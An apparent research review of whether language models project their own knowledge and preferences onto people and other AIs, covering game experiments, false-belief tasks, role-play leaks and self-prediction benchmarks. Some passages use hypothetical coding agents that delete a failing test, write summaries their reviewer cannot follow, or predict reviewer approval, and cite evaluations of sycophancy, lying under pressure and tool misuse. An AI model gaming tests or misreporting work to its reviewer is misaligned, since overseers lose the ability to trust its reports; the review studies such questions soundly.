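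Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues from experiments with the Qwen 2.5 family that a model's size fixes its level, and that the model doesn't revise it during a game. Part of the evidence comes from a game in which four players decide over ten rounds how much to pay into a common pot. People contribute about half their money at first and less in later rounds, whereas the models' contributions held steady or rose. But each model played with copies of itself, which may have given it little reason to lower its expectations of the others.

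### People, AIs and "AI models like you"

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, varied only the description of the opponents. Twenty-eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played the two-thirds game 50 times against each of three groups: humans, other AI models, and "AI models like you". That makes 4,200 trials. In 21 of the models, the guesses were clearly lower against AIs. Across these 21, the median was 20 against humans and 0 against either group of AIs. Kim classed the other seven as making no clear or consistent distinction. Some typical medians:

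| Model | Against humans | Against other AIs | Against AIs like itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 10 | 10.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These results fit the HSE study better than they appear to, because models can rank people far below AIs and still expect more reasoning from them than Nagel's students showed. A guess of 20 implies that the model expects people to average 30, while Nagel's students averaged 37.

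Both studies tested three of the same models. GPT-4o's average guess against people was about the same in each. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 20 in Kim's experiment and 16 in the HSE study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 21 and 15. The HSE prompt described the model as its opponents' equal, so the lower guesses there would fit the idea that a model attributes more of its own reasoning to opponents it is told are like it. But Kim also gave Claude and Gemini large reasoning budgets, so the prompts may not explain the difference.

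Kim's results are the best evidence here against simple self-projection. A model that expected people to play as it does against its own kind would guess near 0 against them. But the 13 of 21 models whose median guess was 0 against AIs like themselves had medians against humans that averaged 19.7. For the eight models that guessed higher against their own kind, the average was 19.6, so how a model expected its own kind to play made almost no difference to how it expected people to play.

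The weaker models' results are harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 nano each had a median that stayed the same against all three groups. They may have projected their own choices onto their opponents, or they may have ignored the description of the opponents.

The capable models may also have recalled what people do in this game, which textbooks discuss at length. Six of the 21 models had a median answer of exactly 22 against humans, which is the standard level-2 answer. Alekseenko and colleagues tried to prevent recall by presenting the game as a television contest with stones instead of numbers. Most results were similar, but a strong model could still recognise the game. An unfamiliar game would better test whether models can distinguish people from themselves without relying on a remembered answer.

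### Is it self-awareness?

Kim calls the 21 models "self-aware", meaning that they reason differently depending on the type of opponent. He makes no claim about consciousness, but the label is still misleading, because a player can believe that computers calculate better than people without knowing anything about itself. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that people also expect language models to play this game rationally, and they can expect this without thinking that they are language models themselves.

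Some of the classifications are also odd. Gemini 2.0 Flash guessed significantly lower against AIs than against humans, but Kim classifies it as lacking self-awareness because its median guess was half a point higher against AIs like itself than against other AIs. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which Kim also puts among the seven, guessed 15 against humans and 3 against other AIs.

The words "like you" bear more directly on self-knowledge, but their effect was small. They lowered the median guess by an average of 1.15 points across the 21 models, and made no difference for 13 of them, mostly because those models' median guess was already 0. The phrase may also hint that the opponents are advanced. "Other AI models" could include weak ones, so a model that knows it is strong should expect better play from its equals. That would take some self-knowledge, though less than modelling its own decisions.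 One test would be to tell Claude that it faces "AI models like GPT-5", and GPT-5 that it faces "AI models like Claude". If the guesses fell as much as they did with "like you", the effect would come from the opponents' implied strength.

Questionnaire results support Kim's ranking of models above people. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), every model tested rated itself more rational than humans in decision-making. GPT-4o was among them, but in the gambling study it predicted that people would choose almost exactly as rationally as it did. A model's ratings of people in general may therefore be a poor guide to its predictions in a particular case.

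### How to separate projection from assumed rationality

Most of these experiments can't separate the two explanations because the models' own choices were close to rational. A better test needs models whose preferences are neither rational nor common among people. Suppose the choice is between $50 for certain and a 50% chance of $90, which has an expected value of $45. A predictor that assumes people are rational will predict that they take the $50, and so will one that accounts for people's general dislike of risk. If a model chooses the gamble and predicts that most people will too, projection is the natural explanation.

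Language models seem to differ enough in their attitudes to risk to test whether they project those attitudes onto people. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that in one gambling task, GPT and Gemini models were more risk-averse than people, while Claude and DeepSeek models were strongly risk-seeking. If these models projected their own attitudes when predicting the choices of the same group of people, the risk-seeking models would predict more gambling.

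A correlation between a model's choices and its predictions of people's choices would not show which influences the other, because models also copy people. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two invented currencies of equal value and said that people preferred one of them. The models then favoured that currency in their own choices, even when the reported behaviour did not indicate a preference, as when people took 12 units of one currency over 11 of the other. A model's choice can therefore match its prediction because information about people's preferences shaped the choice.

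To rule this out, researchers could change a model's taste for risk directly by training one copy to take risky gambles and another to avoid them, with no mention of what anyone else does. They could then ask both copies to predict the same people's choices. The difference between the predictions would measure projection, much as the gap between the two groups of students does in the sandwich-board study. In the number game, asking for the expected average separately from the guess would help. *BehaviorBench* (2026) already treats predicting a person and choosing for oneself as separate tasks, and it compares models' guesses with records of real human games.

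None of these studies involved an overseer, but the same design would extend to one. The two copies could be coding agents, one trained to accept a small risk of losing data and the other to refuse it. Both would be given the same record of a reviewer's past decisions and asked to predict which changes she will approve. If the risk-tolerant agent predicted more approvals for risky changes than the other agent did, it would be attributing its own risk tolerance to the reviewer despite having evidence of hers.

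## Do language models confuse what they know with what others know?

Experimenters have trouble finding out what a language model prefers, but they can control what it knows. They can put a fact in the prompt, describe someone who has had no chance to learn it, and ask the model what that person will do. If changing only that fact changes the prediction, the model is predicting from its own knowledge. AI agents often know things their overseers don't. A coding agent, for instance, has usually read files and error messages that its reviewer never opens.

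### The false-belief task

In the standard test, a child has to say where Sally will look for a ball that someone moved while she was away. The test depends on Sally being wrong about where the ball is. If she had seen it moved, the child could answer correctly just by reporting its location, without thinking about Sally.

In *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* (2021), Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues acted out the task for 230 children with stick figures and four coloured boxes, to find out how much of the difficulty comes from setting one's own knowledge aside. In half the stories, the children heard which box the ball was in now. In the other half, they heard only that it was no longer where Sally had left it. Three-year-olds had an estimated 58% chance of answering correctly when they didn't know where the ball was, and 26% when they did. For older children, the figure was between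 50% and 60% either way. Children who knew the new location and answered wrongly chose that location 80% of the time. It seems that many three-year-olds understand that Sally can be mistaken, but can't keep what they know out of their prediction.

Researchers disputed in 2023 and 2024 whether language models can pass such tests. Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved 75% of his false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do, according to the review *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). Ullman objected in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) that small changes to the stories produced wrong answers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one altered story, in which someone finds a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that the finder would know what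 was inside. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, found that models and people both made almost no mistakes on the ordinary task. The GPT models did make mistakes on the altered versions, but people failed half of them too. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, traced many of the models' failures to a missing common-sense inference, that a person who sees a transparent container knows what it holds. This mistake is not a curse of knowledge, because the prompt states that the bag contains popcorn, and a model that attributed its own knowledge to the finder would have answered correctly.

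### Where will Alice look for her violin?

Adults rarely fail the task with Sally's ball, so in 2007 the psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom designed a more sensitive one that asks for probabilities. Yongsatianchot gave a text version to three OpenAI models and published the results in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). It goes like this:

1. Four containers stand in a row, in the order blue, purple, red, green. Alice puts her violin in the blue one and goes outside.
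2. Her sister moves the violin to another container, then rearranges the row to red, green, purple, blue.
3. Alice comes back. The model gives the percentage chance that she will look first in each container.

In the three versions of the prompt, the violin's current container is unspecified, red, or purple. The red container stands where the blue one used to be, so Alice might conceivably go to it out of habit, but she has no reason to choose the purple one. Her belief is the same in every version, so any difference between the answers must come from what the model was told about the violin's location.

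Over 1,350 trials with different names, objects and colours, GPT-5 gave the blue container about 100% and the red one about 0% in every version, so it showed no curse of knowledge. The people in Birch and Bloom's study did show it, giving the blue container 71% and the red one 23% when they didn't know where the violin was, but 59% and 34% when they knew it was in the red one.

The contrast with people is smaller than the original human experiment suggests. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated that experiment seven times with larger samples. On average, knowing that the violin was in the red container raised that container's rating by about 4 points, compared with 11 in the original.

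GPT-5 may also have recognised the experiment. When Yongsatianchot asked it to predict how people would answer, it mentioned research findings in roughly half of its reasoning. It predicted that people would give the blue container 80–85%, more than they do but less than its own 100%. Its reasoning mentioned that people's own knowledge might sway them in at most 21% of cases. So GPT-5 lacked the bias and underestimated it in others. As in the gambling experiments, it may have projected its own thinking onto people or assumed that they are rational.

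The older models reasoned less well. GPT-4o mini assigned the blue container a probability of only 12–35% and spread the rest over the other containers, as if it had been asked where the violin might be. This is a clear case of self-projection, because the model attributed its own beliefs about the violin, including its uncertainty, to Alice.

GPT-4o gave the blue container a probability of 43% when it didn't know where the violin was and about 77% when it did, which is the opposite of what a curse of knowledge would produce. When it didn't know, 70% of its answers showed the same error as GPT-4o mini's. When it did know, it was usually right, but its wrong answers put 100% on the red container, which now stood in the blue one's old place. GPT-4o had apparently assumed that Alice would remember the place and not the colour. This error isn't self-projection, because the model made it even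 when it knew that the violin was in the purple container.

### Moldy crisps and a hidden snake

A model can answer correctly when asked what someone knows and still not use the answer. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of crisps has mould in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions, each with two options. Is Mary likely to know about the mould? Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? And if she pays, is that reasonable?

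The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models:

| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Guessing would score 50%. The wrong answer to the second question is always what Mary would do if she knew about the mould, so a score well below 50% means that the model regularly predicts her behaviour from its own knowledge. In the third column, GPT-4o judged the characters' ordinary behaviour unreasonable in 85% of the stories, even though it almost always recognised that they were unaware of the problem.

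In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. The model has to predict whether he will offer to help or keep his distance and call animal control. Reasoning step by step, GPT-4o noted that the toolbox contained a snake, concluded that the neighbour's main concern would be safety, and chose animal control, without considering whether he knew about the snake.

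Some of these errors may have other causes. A story that opens with mould or a snake usually comes back to it, so a model trained on a lot of fiction might predict that Mary will discover the mould. A model might also answer as if the question were about what people ought to do. Gu and colleagues could have narrowed down the cause with a second version of each story in which the hidden fact was harmless.

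When Gu and colleagues put each model's own answer to the first question back in its prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting behaviour rose from 50% to 83%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67% to 97%. Claude's accuracy in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable rose from 25% to 84%, but GPT-4o's reached only 42%. Telling the models to think step by step helped less, and a general instruction to consider everyone's mental state hardly helped. The models could work out what Mary knew, but often didn't unless someone asked. Engelmann and Strobel's students similarly ignored information about others that they first had to deduce.

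Saxena, Janzen and Maaß repeated the test on three smaller models in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (October 2026). Llama 3.1 8B identified what the characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2%, and a little extra training on a solved example raised it to 69.7%. Showing the model a solved example in the prompt instead raised it to 66.0%, but lowered its accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. Evidently, a model can get better at predicting what an uninformed person will do without getting better at judging whether that behaviour is reasonable.

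Gu and colleagues had measured 88%, 39% and 55% for the same Llama model on the three questions, so the exact scores depend on how the questions are asked. Both studies found a gap between the scores on the first two questions. Neither study tested the leading models of 2026, and GPT-5, the newest in the table above, is now well behind them.

### Characters who repeat what they couldn't hear

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested some of the leading models on role-playing, which is closer to action than answering a multiple-choice question. Video games and simulations use language models to speak as characters. The software typically gives the model a record of the whole scene, including who can hear whom and which languages each character knows, so the model has to speak as someone who knows less than it does.

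In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. A character who knows no Spanish overhears them, and a companion asks her what they said. In other scenes the mechanics' words are in English, but the record marks them as inaudible to her. Each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. Zhang measured the leak as

share of replies naming the scene's own fact − share naming the twin's fact

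in percentage points. A character who happens to guess "the warehouse" scores a hit in one version and an equal miss in the other, so lucky guesses cancel out. This is the earlier test for projection, applied to knowledge instead of choices.

Across 11 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the leak averaged 67 points for speech in an unknown language and 72 points for inaudible speech. One character, asked about words she couldn't have heard, reported "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer." When the companion asked directly what the speakers had said, the results were as follows:

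| Model | Unknown language | Inaudible English |
|---|---|---|
| 11 open-weight models (average) | 82 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The last six models are proprietary. They passed on nearly everything the character could hear and understand, so they were not simply being evasive. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5.5's leak in the first column fell to 3 points.

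Most of the open-weight models correctly judged what the character could perceive. In a separate prompt, Zhang showed each model the same scene and asked whether the character could hear and understand the speech. For the foreign languages, 10 of the 11 models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes answered correctly, the leak was 68 points, no lower than overall. Some replies contained both the correct answer and the leak. In one, the character said that the others were discussing an envelope, that she couldn't understand a word of it, and that it had something to do with the parking lot.

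The leak also affected what the characters did. In a second set of scenes, four of the open-weight models had to choose which of two places their character would search. They chose the first place 49 to 63 percentage points more often when the hidden fact pointed there instead of to the second, although the character had no way of learning the fact.

Some stronger models behaved well only in certain prompt formats. Gemma-4-31B leaked no inaudible speech in one format, but its leak rose to 62 points when Zhang changed only the arrangement of the scene's record. Changing the description of the character raised Qwen3.8-27B's leak from 9 to 68. Changing several such details at once raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0 to 21 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from under 1 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1. A low leak in one format is therefore weak evidence of a low leak in another,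 at least for models other than those four.

### Filtering the story first

One way to keep a model's own knowledge out of its predictions is to remove that knowledge before it predicts. SimToM, a method introduced by Wilf and colleagues in 2024 and inspired by simulation theory, does this in two steps. First, the model goes through the story and lists only the events that the character knows about. For Mary, the list would include picking up the can and walking to the cashier, but not the mould. This step does the quarantining that simulation theorists say people find so hard. The model then answers the question from that list.

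Saxena and colleagues tried a version of it and found modest gains. On OpenToM, a set of stories whose characters have seen different things, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 40.5% to 45.6%. Giving the model solved examples raised it to 60.4%. One likely reason for the small gain is that their second prompt contained the full story as well as the list. The prompt told the model to use only the list, but the rest of the story could still influence its answers.

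Zhang compared several filters in the role-playing scenes. Asking the model to list what the character could perceive, then reply from that list, reduced the leak by 65% and barely affected what the character could legitimately report. This worked only when the list left out the hidden fact, which GLM-4.7-Flash included in 91% of its lists for foreign speech. In another variant, the models often removed too much. Qwen3.8-27B reduced a Japanese sentence to a note that someone had spoken Japanese, even when the character spoke the language. Letting the models reason before replying made little difference on average, although it cut Qwen3.8-27B's leak of inaudible speech from 73 points to 18.

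The only complete success came from a filter outside the model. When the character couldn't perceive an event, the software replaced it with whatever she could still observe, such as someone putting an object away. The average leak across the open-weight models fell from 61 points to zero, and the characters reported permitted facts as often as before. But the filter needs information about who can perceive what, which a game can supply because its designers wrote the rules. An agent at work would have to infer what its reviewer has read, and the errors of GLM-4.7-Flash suggest that the agent's own knowledge can distort that inference too.

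### Answering a question and using the answer

Researchers distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to say what someone believes, from functional theory of mind, the ability to act on that knowledge. Models can also show the first but fail at the second in cooperative tasks. *ToMAS* (2026) cites an experiment in simulated households in which leading models could report their partner's beliefs but scored 0% on the hardest problems that required using those beliefs.

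When a model fails to use a correct answer, the failure counts as self-projection if the model fills the gap with its own knowledge. The role-playing models did this, since their replies changed with a fact that only the model could know. A model might instead know that its partner hasn't seen the key and still do nothing useful because it plans badly. The errors about Mary also suggest self-projection, but the evidence is weaker without twin stories.

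Zhang found that the models leaked 76 and 81 points when they wrote the character's line as the scene's author, nearly as much as when they played her. Fiction often translates foreign speech for the reader and reports what the characters missed, so the models may have been continuing a story as an all-knowing narrator, without ever putting themselves in the character's place. That would still be self-projection, since the errors follow the model's own knowledge, but it suggests a different remedy. A model that slips into narration needs a reminder of whose viewpoint it is writing from more than it needs a better theory of other minds.

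Asking a model about its overseer may not reveal how it will treat her. A coding agent could correctly answer that the reviewer hasn't seen a failed test, and then write her a summary that makes sense only to someone who has. It could also predict that she will reject the change because of that failure. Researchers could test this with the twin method by giving the agent one of two private test results, keeping the reviewer's file the same, and comparing its predictions of her decision under each result.

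## Can a language model predict itself, and does that help it predict other AIs?

Another language model may review a coding agent's work. Suppose the agent has deleted a failing test and has to predict whether the reviewer will object. It could simulate the review by judging the change as a reviewer would, or it could consult a description of itself, such as "I object when someone deletes a test", and assume the reviewer behaves the same way.

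Simulation requires no self-knowledge, and KataGo does it without any description of how it plays. An agent that relies on a self-description can be wrong even about an exact copy of itself if the description is inaccurate. A language model could use simulation, because it can work through almost any situation in a prompt, or it could use a self-description, because it has read a great deal about how AI assistants behave.

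### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can know something about its own behaviour that an observer with the same evidence can't. They recorded a model's answers to many prompts. In separate sessions, they asked it about a property of the answer it would give, such as the second character or whether it would favour a short-term option. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on these questions and the correct replies, then fine-tuned a different model on the same records. If the records were the only useful information, the two models should have predicted the first model's behaviour about equally well.

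| Model whose behaviour is in question | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model was thus 13 to 17 points better at predicting itself than the other model was at predicting it. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, by working out the answer it would give and then reading the property from that answer. Another of their results supports this. When they trained a model further to change its behaviour, its predictions followed the new behaviour, whereas predictions based on a stored self-description would have been out of date.

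The method failed on harder tasks. It didn't help models predict features of long outputs, predict whether a user's opinion would sway them, or coordinate with copies of themselves.

Song and colleagues objected in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) that a gap like the one in the table could come from differences in the two models' training, without any introspection. They found that a model predicts another model better the more similar the two are, and that it has no advantage in predicting itself beyond what similarity gives it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding but still counts this advantage from similarity as a kind of privileged access, since no other model has exactly the same learned concepts.

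For predicting other AIs, similarity between models matters more than the dispute about introspection. A model that simulates itself should predict closely related models well and unfamiliar ones badly. Song and colleagues report roughly this pattern, but shared training text could produce it without simulation.

### Models without the extra training

Models that haven't been trained to predict themselves are much worse at it. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested 15 models on three tasks where guessing would score 50%. In one, a model listed five words it associated with a target word, then had to identify in a new session which words in a set it had listed. The best model, o4-mini, was right 63% of the time. Nearly all the models picked far too many words, as if they had been asked which ones go with the target.

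In another test, models predicted whether they would answer or refuse a request. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 32%, and for nearly all the models, most errors came from predicting a refusal and then answering. In the remaining test, models ranked four questions by how hard they would find them. Larger models scored around 70% and smaller ones around 60%, but reasoning models did no better than others (68.3% against 68.7%).

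A model might know more about itself than it can report, so *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a research report on LessWrong, measures self-knowledge through decisions. In its Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise its team's score by either answering each hard question or passing it to a teammate whose accuracy it has already seen. An earlier test showed which questions the model can answer alone, so the researchers can check whether it keeps those and passes on the rest. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect self-knowledge, the best score was 0.32, and some of that may come from visible cues such as the length of the question.

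Some models delegated too much and others too little. The general pattern was the same in a version with no teammate, where a model could pass instead, so these mistakes seem to have come from the models misjudging themselves rather than the partner.

The report's Second Chance Game comes closer to simulation. The model sees an old question, is told its earlier answer was wrong, and must choose a different one without seeing the first. To change its answer reliably, it has to work out what it would have said. As a control, the researchers instead told it that the answer had been lost in transmission. Several models changed their answers more often than in the control. When they changed their answers, the four models whose probabilities were available picked their original second choice 44% to 73% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick among the three remaining options. The researchers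 suspected that most models used a substitute for self-modelling, such as adding randomness. The later paper, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), concludes that several models' results are hard to explain without some self-modelling.

Newer models still make mistakes when predicting their own behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested 18 models on questions about their own behaviour. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered a school arithmetic problem with 623. When a short misleading statement was added, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine out of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Asked in advance whether the statement would change their answer, both models said it would not.

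In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code for a certain task would call a common built-in function, reasoning that this was the usual way to write it. Only one of the five programs it wrote did so. Zeng and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate failures, so the examples don't show how often such errors happen. But Claude's reasoning is revealing because it describes how programmers in general would solve the task.

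### What training adds

Zeng and colleagues also trained three open-weight models with rewards for correct predictions about themselves, and all three improved. They then tested whether a model can predict itself better than another model can. They trained Llama and Qwen to estimate how often a change to a prompt would alter an answer, and had each predict both itself and the other. Qwen, the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. When they paired Qwen with GPT-OSS-20B instead, each model had an advantage in predicting itself.

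Two other experiments found no such advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained a Qwen and a Llama model each on claims about its own behaviour and on claims about the other's. Each model then predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had larger Qwen and Llama models predict whether answers would be correct. Neither was better at this for its own answers, and the predictor's strength mattered more than whether it was predicting itself.

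Two papers offer evidence on the other side. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models explain their own internal workings better than other models can, even when those other models are more capable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help others predict it more than explanations by models from other families do. A model is more likely to have privileged access to its internal workings than to its behaviour, since anyone with enough records can study its behaviour. But an agent that has to predict a reviewer's decisions needs to know about the reviewer's behaviour.

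Training can also give a model a description of itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices according to randomly chosen preferences. In a separate conversation, the models could report how much weight they gave to each consideration. Untrained models' reports hardly correlated with the random weights (0.10 and −0.01), so the trained models weren't guessing from what people usually prefer. But they may have looked up a fact about their preferences that fine-tuning had stored, without observing their own decisions.

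### One description for all AI assistants

The largest test of self-descriptions comes from Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, on nine evaluations of behaviour such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. Each evaluation covers many conditions. For sycophancy, a condition is an academic subject, and the measure is how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user disagrees. A good predictor should know in which subjects a model gives way most often. The table shows how well various predictions correlated with a model's measured behaviour across the conditions:

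| Prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

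A model's predictions of its own behavior were no worse when the question didn't mention the model, and other models' descriptions of themselves predicted its behavior at least as well as its own answers did. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models apply a general theory of how AI assistants behave and phrase it in the first person. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not clearly better than smaller models at identifying which tendencies were their own. Kim's number-guessing results are consistent with this, since most models' guesses changed little or not at all when the wording was "AI models like you" instead of "other AI models".

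Naming the model had one clear effect. Models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. Their flattering view of themselves evidently did not extend to other AIs, so an agent of this kind might accept that an AI reviewer can give in under pressure but deny that it would do so itself.

*Looking Inward* asked models for a different kind of prediction, which may explain why its results seem to conflict with these. A model can predict the second character of one answer by computing the answer. But it would have to simulate hundreds of conversations to predict how often it gives way in law compared with physics, and Blandfort and Pawar point out that no single run of the network contains that rate. When they fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at predicting the recorded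 behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved, so a model could partly be describing its earlier behaviour.

A self-description that is accurate in conversation may also be wrong when the model works as an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that reading a short description of a dilemma differs too much from encountering the same situation at work, where the relevant facts may be scattered across emails and files and the model can act through tools. They call their evidence preliminary.

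### Whose behaviour do the errors resemble?

Most experiments in which models predict other models report only how often the predictions are right, and even Song and colleagues' similarity result measures accuracy. Accuracy alone can't show whether a model's wrong predictions tend to match its own behaviour, as they would if it were projecting itself onto the other model.

In a side experiment, Blandfort and Pawar showed six models exact test questions from various academic subjects and asked each to predict how well a named model would do on them. When model A predicted model B's performance, its predictions correlated at 0.28 with A's own results and at only 0.21 with B's. The researchers call this an answerer signature. When a model reads a question, it starts trying to solve it, and how that attempt goes seems to affect its prediction, whichever model the prompt names.

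This is the most direct sign of self-projection between language models in these studies, but it is weak. The models largely agreed on which subjects were hard, and the researchers estimated that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. A's and B's results were therefore so alike that a small difference between two correlations is little evidence. On an evaluation of harmful behaviour, the leak accounted for almost all of models' apparent advantage in predicting themselves. It accounted for less on the academic subjects, where models' predictions about themselves correlated at 0.41 with their own results, well above 0.28. On held-out data, though, models' answers about themselves fitted other models' academic results almost as well as their own (0.40 against 0.43).

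A stronger test would use only questions on which the two models behave differently. When A gives way to a user's objection and B does not, A might wrongly predict that B will give way too. When A holds firm and B gives way, A might wrongly predict that B will hold firm. Comparing how often A makes each error would also correct for any general tendency to expect sycophancy. Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations of agents following company policies would suit this test well, since nearly all of the reliable variation in them was specific to each model.

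### Agents designed to project

Some researchers have built self-projection into agents on purpose. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu et al., 2018) introduced Self Other-Modeling for games in which each player has a hidden goal. The agent assumes that the other player would act as it would, but may have a different goal.

A single network, f, with one set of weights θ, does both jobs:

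acting: f(own state, own goal, estimate of the other's goal; θ)

inferring: f(other's state, estimate of the other's goal, own goal; θ)

To infer the other player's goal, the agent puts itself in that player's position and adjusts the estimated goal until its own policy makes the observed moves likely. Suppose the other player wants either red coins or blue ones, and moves left three times. In its place, the agent would move left 80% of the time if it wanted red and 30% if it wanted blue. The method minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each move is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the policy gave it. Over the three moves, the loss totals 0.67 for red and 3.61 for blue, so the estimate shifts towards red. The agent then uses this estimate to choose its own move.

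Raileanu and colleagues tried this in three games, some cooperative and some adversarial, and found that agents learned better policies by using their estimates of the other player's goal.

The inference is sound only if the two players would behave alike when they wanted the same thing. If the other player wants blue but goes left to avoid a narrow passage that the agent would use, the agent will wrongly conclude that the other player wants red. It mistakes any difference in habits for a difference in goals, much as the students in the sandwich-board study drew conclusions about the character of those who chose differently.

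The formulas also contain something like a curse of knowledge, because the agent assumes the other player already knows its goal. When the agent acts, the third input is its estimate of the other player's goal, since it doesn't know the real one. When it imagines being the other player, it uses its own true goal as the third input.

### Writing a separate program for the other agent

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang et al., 2025) introduces ROTE, a method for modelling other agents without using the modelling agent's own policy. ROTE gives a language model a record of what another agent has done and prompts it to write many short Python programs that could have produced that behaviour. One program might patrol the edge of the map, and another might find and collect green blocks.

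ROTE then weighs the programs by Bayes's rule:

P(program | history) ∝ P(program) × P(history | program)

Each program predicts one action at every step. ROTE gives the predicted action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the others, so one wrong prediction doesn't rule a program out. With five possible actions and ε = 0.1, the predicted action gets 0.9 and each of the others gets 0.025. If the patrol program predicts all three moves correctly and the collecting program predicts only two, their likelihoods are 0.9³ = 0.729 and 0.9² × 0.025 ≈ 0.020. If the two programs were equally likely at the start, the patrol program now has a probability of 97%. ROTE predicts the next action by running the most probable programs and averaging their predictions, weighted by each program's probability.

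Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world and in a simulated household, where it predicted the actions of a robot run by a language model. ROTE was up to 50% more accurate than the alternatives, which included asking a language model directly for the next action. In the grid world, it also predicted human players about as well as other people did. The comparison measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the direct predictions went wrong by resembling what the predicting model would have done itself.

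ROTE could still project in a subtler way, because it can only assign probability to programs that its language model has written. If that model would never behave in some way, it might not write a program that does. More observations can't raise the probability of a missing program, just as more search can't add a missing reply to search-contempt's frozen list.

A coding agent could use the same approach to predict its reviewer. One program might reject every change that deletes a test, and another might accept the deletion if the remaining tests pass. A single past decision about a deleted test could strongly favour one program, whatever the agent itself would have decided. But ROTE works best on routine behaviour that a short script can capture, and a reviewer who weighs each case on its merits may not follow a script.

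## Do AI systems cooperate more when they believe they face a copy?

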